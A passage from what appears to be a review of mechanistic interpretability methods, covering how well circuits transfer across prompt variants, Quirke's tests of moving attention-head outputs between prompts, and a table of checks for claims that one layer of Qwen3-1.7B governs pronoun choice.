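| Linking entities, such as an object and its box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The contrast between repeated sequences and IOI suggests that "the induction circuit" may be a safer description than "the IOI circuit". But the sequence task had only three versions, and more varied repeats might have produced more failures. If one version's circuit works on another version but not the reverse, the first circuit may include everything the second version needs. The strongest evidence for separate mechanisms is therefore the seven pairs that failed in both directions.

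An entity's position in a list can matter as much as the wording of a prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first entity recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that models use different mechanisms to retrieve entities at different positions in a list.

Pooling examples can hide such differences. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition with questions about linked entities, they found a single circuit that recovered 92% of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on addition and 70% on linking entities. Of that circuit's connections, 15% appeared only in the separate addition circuit and 55% only in the separate linking circuit. A pronoun dataset could similarly mix texts where gender identifies the referent with texts that require knowledge of the world. A late layer might matter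 for only one kind of text, even though it appeared in the circuit for the whole dataset.

### Moving a head's supposed role to another prompt

A head may not store information in a form the model could use elsewhere, even if removing the head harms a behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its output repairs the damage. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether the information could be reused by moving heads' outputs between prompts.

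The main example is Qwen2.5-7B on questions about adding and subtracting times. Zeroing five selected heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of questions. A probe could decode task information from the heads. Restoring the leading head, L0H0, while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the damage from removing it. These three results might suggest that L0H0 determines which operation the model performs.

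Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the patch raised the log probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.338. The head had carried over general information about the source prompt rather than an instruction to add, although the first result on its own looks like a successful transfer.

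Only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type received the full set of transfer tests, and none showed a clean transfer of the operation. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and each question type had only 25 questions.

The failures do not prove that the models lack a transferable instruction. As a check, Quirke added a known task vector to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task, which raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified something else. So the method can detect some transferable information, but it may miss information that has to override an instruction.

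Quirke's results also don't conflict with those of Variengien and Winsor, who successfully transplanted a question from one story to another. They copied the whole residual stream at the last token, while Quirke's main tests copied the outputs of single heads or small groups. A model could have a representation of a request that can be transplanted even though no single head contains it.

The equivalent test for pronouns would copy a head's output from a text where the antecedent is a woman into one where the antecedent is a man. If the head carries information about the antecedent, this should raise the probability of "her" more than copying the output from another text about a man does. A second control should use a source text that contains "her" but has a male antecedent, in case the head only carries over a recent pronoun.

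### Checks for a claim about one layer

Suppose researchers claim that layer 23 of Qwen3-1.7B is needed to choose pronouns and for little else. The claim would be much stronger if it passed these checks:

| Check | What to do | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Matched controls | Remove random components of the same type and number at similar depths. Also replace the layer's output with its output on a different text that needs the same pronoun. | Either control does about as much damage as removing the layer. |
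| Several ablation types | Compare zero, mean and resample ablation. | Only zero ablation has a large effect. |
| Joint ablations | Remove the layer together with other layers, especially later ones that respond to its loss. | The joint loss is much larger than the sum of the separate losses, so other layers can do part of the job. |
| A second task | Measure copying of random repeats and loss on unrelated text after the same ablation. | These suffer about as much as pronoun choice. |
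| Held-out prompts | Select components on one set of texts, then test them with new names, verbs and sentence structures. | The effect shrinks sharply on the new texts. |
| Other models | Repeat the experiment with other model families and training runs. | The effect disappears or moves to a different depth. |

The last check matters only if the researchers want to generalise. A different result in Llama would not refute a claim about Qwen, but it would count against a general claim that late layers determine which pronoun a model produces. A few heads can pass the specificity checks more easily than a whole layer can.

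Joint ablation is more practical when limited to pairs of layers. A 28-layer model has 268 million combinations of layers but only 378 pairs, and 27 of those include layer 23. Testing these 27 pairs would reveal most cases where a single other layer compensates for removing layer 23, but not cases where several layers each compensate for a small part.
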